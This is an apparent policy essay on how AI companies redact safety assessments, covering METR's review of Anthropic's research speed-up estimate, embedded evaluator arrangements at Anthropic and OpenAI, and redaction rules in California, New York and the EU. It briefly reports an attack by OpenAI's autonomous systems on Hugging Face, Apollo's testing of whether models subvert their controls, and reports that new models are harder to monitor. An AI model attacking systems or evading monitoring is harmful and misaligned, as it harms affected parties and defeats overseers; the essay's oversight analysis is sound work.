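METR calculated from figures in the full version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. This is 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that accurately. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

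Someone who read only the public wording could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 times. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, which was a fair reading of what Anthropic had published. Anthropic also privately thought the speed-up was probably below two, but it had presented this best guess to the public as a firm finding.

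None of this protected a method. A competitor could not have learned a method from the sentence "The speed-up is probably a little under two, but it may be more", and Anthropic could have published it without revealing any of the figures behind it.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and read the November assessment but was not one of its investigators, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what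 it expected from future models.

METR's access therefore gave the public a more accurate picture, but not until 83 days after Anthropic's original statement. If AI is doubling the pace of research, a delay that long matters more than it used to.

### A request from Parliament

British politicians soon complained about the redactions. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment and an explanation of the redactions.

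Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The company called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. On 5 December, Anthropic still had six days to answer.

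Byrne's distinction is a good one. White had explained why competitors should not see the evidence, but that explanation is a weaker reason for keeping it from members of Parliament who promise not to pass it on. MIRI's reasons for secrecy had the same weakness.

Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak. Parliamentary privilege protects members from lawsuits over what they say in the House, so a confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce against them. The committee might also struggle to interpret raw training data, as Open Philanthropy struggled with MIRI's mathematics. As a compromise, Anthropic could let the UK's AI Security Institute read the full version and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. White's letter says Anthropic already works with the institute on the safety and security of its models.

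Byrne also complained that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced fears that AI companies care more about competing than about public safety. The redactions might serve both competition and safety, because publishing details that help Anthropic's competitors would also speed up the race, and Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for the industry to slow down. The committee can't judge how much weight each reason deserves without seeing the redacted details.

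A Commons committee can formally demand documents but has little practical power to punish an American company that refuses. The US Congress has more, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and whatever else the company knows.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that looks for scheming by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and much depends on the company's own procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo says pre-release testing could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face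 in 2026.

After that attack, Anthropic promised in September to let outsiders work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as the reasons for not simply publishing the evidence, and compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

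| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for six people | Separate limits for each organisation |
| Veto over conclusions | None | None, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Payment | None for the 2026 assessment; free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing and equipment |
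| Interviews | One-to-one in 2025; about 15 employees in 2026 | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto the team's published findings. This protection is important, but the November assessment shows that a company can still withhold a lot without using a veto.

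The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to ask assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense when an assessor has found a security hole that the company needs time to fix, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's risk estimate was wrong.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because the conclusion is unflattering. Apollo can explain publicly how the redactions affect its findings.

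The terms for conversations are more troubling. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This stops Apollo from publishing gossip, and employees may be mistaken. But if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a safety test, Apollo would need OpenAI to admit it or would need independent evidence, which is hard to find for a test that never happened. METR's interviews in 2025 had the opposite purpose, to check the company's statements against what its employees believed.

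Transluce, another non-profit, is unusually frank in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* about what its staff will and won't be able to do. It has six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff will see transcripts, internal documents and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

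The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Unreleased models supplied much of the evidence that Anthropic's research was speeding up, and an assessor working under Transluce's terms could not have published that evidence. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, and it can take disputes there too. That committee sits above the company's managers, but it is still part of the company's own board and very different from a parliament.

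### Doubts about access and independence

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing", but an assessor who may speak only to approved people is less likely to hear it. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them, so anyone with a serious complaint about the company would probably keep quiet.

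OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks that the programme is valuable and the assessors are well chosen, but that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. Both judgements seem fair. OpenAI doesn't have to let anyone in, but it used the term "employee-like", and employees can normally talk to their colleagues.

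Other critics doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to refuse the job. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank examiners, because a bank can't send its examiners away.

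In August METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. Anthropic still has some influence even though METR refuses payment, because METR's reputation increasingly depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Expelling METR would look terrible, which gives METR some protection, but a company could instead answer requests more slowly without anyone outside noticing. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the requests that a company refused, as Transluce plans to do.

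The problem is more serious when evaluation is also a business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Listed companies also pay their own auditors, but those auditors work to legal standards and can be sued for carelessness. Embedded evaluators don't yet have common standards for what they should see or how to report it.

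METR's record provides some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It has said publicly that Anthropic failed to support a conclusion and miscounted a survey answer, and that the August report understated the speed-up. But in its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk under discussion was low, which may well have been true each time. Until METR disagrees with Anthropic about something that would stop a release, nobody will know how it behaves in such a dispute, and the public may then have to judge the dispute with most of the evidence redacted.

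## Laws that allow redaction: California, New York and the European Union

METR could tell readers which of its conclusions relied on hidden evidence only because Anthropic had agreed beforehand to let it do so. California and the European Union now have laws on how AI companies must report the risks of their most capable models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws let companies withhold parts of their safety documents from the public. They differ mainly in whether anyone in government reads the full version.

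### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish two kinds of document:

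- **A framework.** This describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- **A transparency report on each new model.** This must appear by the day of release. It includes summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

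A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

The company doesn't need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, it normally sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

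A developer may redact a published document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 doesn't name anyone who may ask to see that original. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Attorney General could probably still get the unredacted original through an ordinary subpoena or a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

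Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a company that size would probably worry more about bad publicity than the fine.

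The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that misled the public about its frontier model would break the law without facing this fine. The clause penalizes failing to publish a compliant document, which should cover publishing one with an unexplained redaction, but it doesn't clearly cover destroying the original text.

An employee may be the Attorney General's best source. A company can't punish employees for reporting a suspected violation of the law if their job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents. One who saw the company black out an embarrassing test result and call it a trade secret could tell the Attorney General. Other employees have to rely on California's general protections for whistleblowers.

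### New York

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have let the state's Attorney General see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

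The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law. They removed the Attorney General's right to see the protocol. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version of New York's law that takes effect in January, as published by the State Senate, has almost the same redaction clause as California's, including the five-year rule. But it requires companies to describe their frameworks "in detail". It also gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

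The most important difference may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers will pay for the office, which can write rules. The Act specifically mentions requiring companies to send the office their frameworks, but doesn't say whether they must send the full versions. Requiring the full versions would restore much of the access that legislators removed, though companies might challenge the rule in court. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to reading confidential documents.

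### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

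The full report must contain far more than California asks for, including:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail
- all test results that bear on the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
- how the company uses the model to develop, supervise or test other models
- the techniques it plans to use over the next six months to develop the model further, including help from other AI systems
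- any information the AI Office needs about changes that significantly affect the risks, such as a much more efficient model design.

Random samples are a good idea because they prevent a company from picking only the answers that make its model look safe. The last two items could include the kind of enabling detail competitors most want, but EU law requires officials to protect trade secrets in what they receive.

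The public gets much less than the EU regulator. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards if published or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the EU code doesn't require it to mark or explain the gaps. The public may therefore know less about what is missing than it would under California's law, even though the EU regulator receives much more information than California's does.

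| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where necessary |
| Must the company explain redactions? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No |
| Who receives the full version | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically, unless the new office requires it | The AI Office |
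| How long the company keeps its records | Five years | Five years | At least ten years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The European fine is for breaking the AI Act, not the code, which is voluntary.

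### One missing number

Suppose a company's internal safety report says that AI has made its research 1.97 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and the company doesn't want competitors to see that number.

In California, the company could publish the sentence with the number blacked out and add a note such as "We have removed an estimate of our research speed, which is a trade secret." Readers would then know that an estimate existed. It would be easier for the company to leave out the number and write that AI has sped up its research "significantly", since the law requires only summaries of its risk assessments. The company would not have to explain the omission because it would have redacted nothing. It could also argue that research speed falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

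The original would stay in the company's files. The quarterly summary for the Office of Emergency Services might include the figure, but the law doesn't require it. New York's rules would produce the same result unless the new office demanded more.

In Europe, the AI Office would see the speed-up estimate if the company included it in the model report. The code requires the company to describe how it uses AI to develop models but doesn't explicitly require an estimate of the speed-up, so the company could leave it out. The AI Office could then ask for it. European readers might never learn that the estimate existed.

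The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report left out the company's doubts about its speed-up estimate, and such omissions would be hard to police. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, so California's Attorney General could ask whether the public wording was misleading. The case would probably be weak, because Anthropic could reply that the wording matched its best estimate, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But an official who had seen only the public version would have had no reason to ask.

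### How the rules worked in 2026

California's rule depends on companies giving useful explanations. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment because the material could accelerate other AI developers. From this, readers learn what Anthropic feared but hardly anything about what it removed. A more specific explanation, which would give away very little more, might be "one figure, our estimate of how much AI speeds up our research, which competitors could use to decide how much to spend on automating theirs".

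SB 53 probably didn't require even the short explanation, because its redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and METR itself published the assessment.

The law doesn't require anyone to count redactions either. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on serious safety incidents, and the Attorney General must report annually on whistleblower reports, both without naming companies. Neither has to say how much companies redacted or whether their reasons were sound.

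The EU has been more active. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most advanced models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine (TIC's en la Web, 2026, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*).

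These requests covered much more than redactions, and some concerned copyright. Companies that signed the code should already have handed over unredacted reports, so the power to demand documents matters most for companies that didn't sign and for subjects the reports don't cover.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows its model was involved. Yet Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's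 blog post. That attack came shortly before the AI Office could impose fines.

A regulator that receives full reports still needs people who can check whether they are right. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, roughly one for each company that received a request. Uuk describes an open letter which pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its supporters, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

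In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Two months later, the open letter still urged the EU to be ready to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removals from the market.

### Who should judge a redaction

Developers have good reasons to redact. California requires them to describe how they protect unreleased models, and too much detail would help a thief. Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, adds that companies often build and test models with other firms' information, which they have promised to keep confidential. Martinez also points out that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, not in the summaries a company sends the state in confidence. This seems a fairly small problem in California,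 because the company writes those summaries itself and can leave out the details.

Leaks are a more serious worry in Europe because the AI Office could hold detailed plans from several leading developers, so one break-in might expose secrets from all of them. American companies may also be reluctant to give their most valuable information to a foreign government. The exception for national security law would matter if the US government restricted the codebreaking discoveries of 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI might then have to leave them out of their reports to the EU.

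Critics object that in California a company decides for itself whether a redaction is necessary, and nobody routinely checks the unredacted text against the company's stated reason. The test is also easy to pass. An unpublished estimate of research speed is probably a trade secret, since competitors would find it useful, and the law doesn't require anyone to consider whether the public's need to know is greater. METR did consider this when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions in 2025.

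The critics are right that this is barely a test. American securities regulators can already ask for the full version of a redacted contract, and California could give its Attorney General the same power without making any secrets public. The official wouldn't need to check every redaction. If one in ten were unjustified, a random sample of 20 would include at least one unjustified redaction 88% of the time. The reviewer would need some technical knowledge, and companies would have to trust the state not to leak, but they already trust METR with much of the same material.

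A right to demand the full version would also help other public bodies, such as the British parliamentary committee that could only ask for METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Could federal law override the states?

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress to override one. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act is in tension with the administration's plan to replace state rules with a single federal standard.

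SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A defence contract that forbids a company to publish certain test results could therefore override the company's duty to report them in California.

In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that it would allow fines of up to $250,000 a day per violation, which would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass, so any federal replacement for the state laws will probably need support from both parties. If Congress overrode the state laws without writing its own rule on redactions, American companies would no longer have to explain their redactions,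 though those that had signed the European code would still have to give the AI Office the full version.
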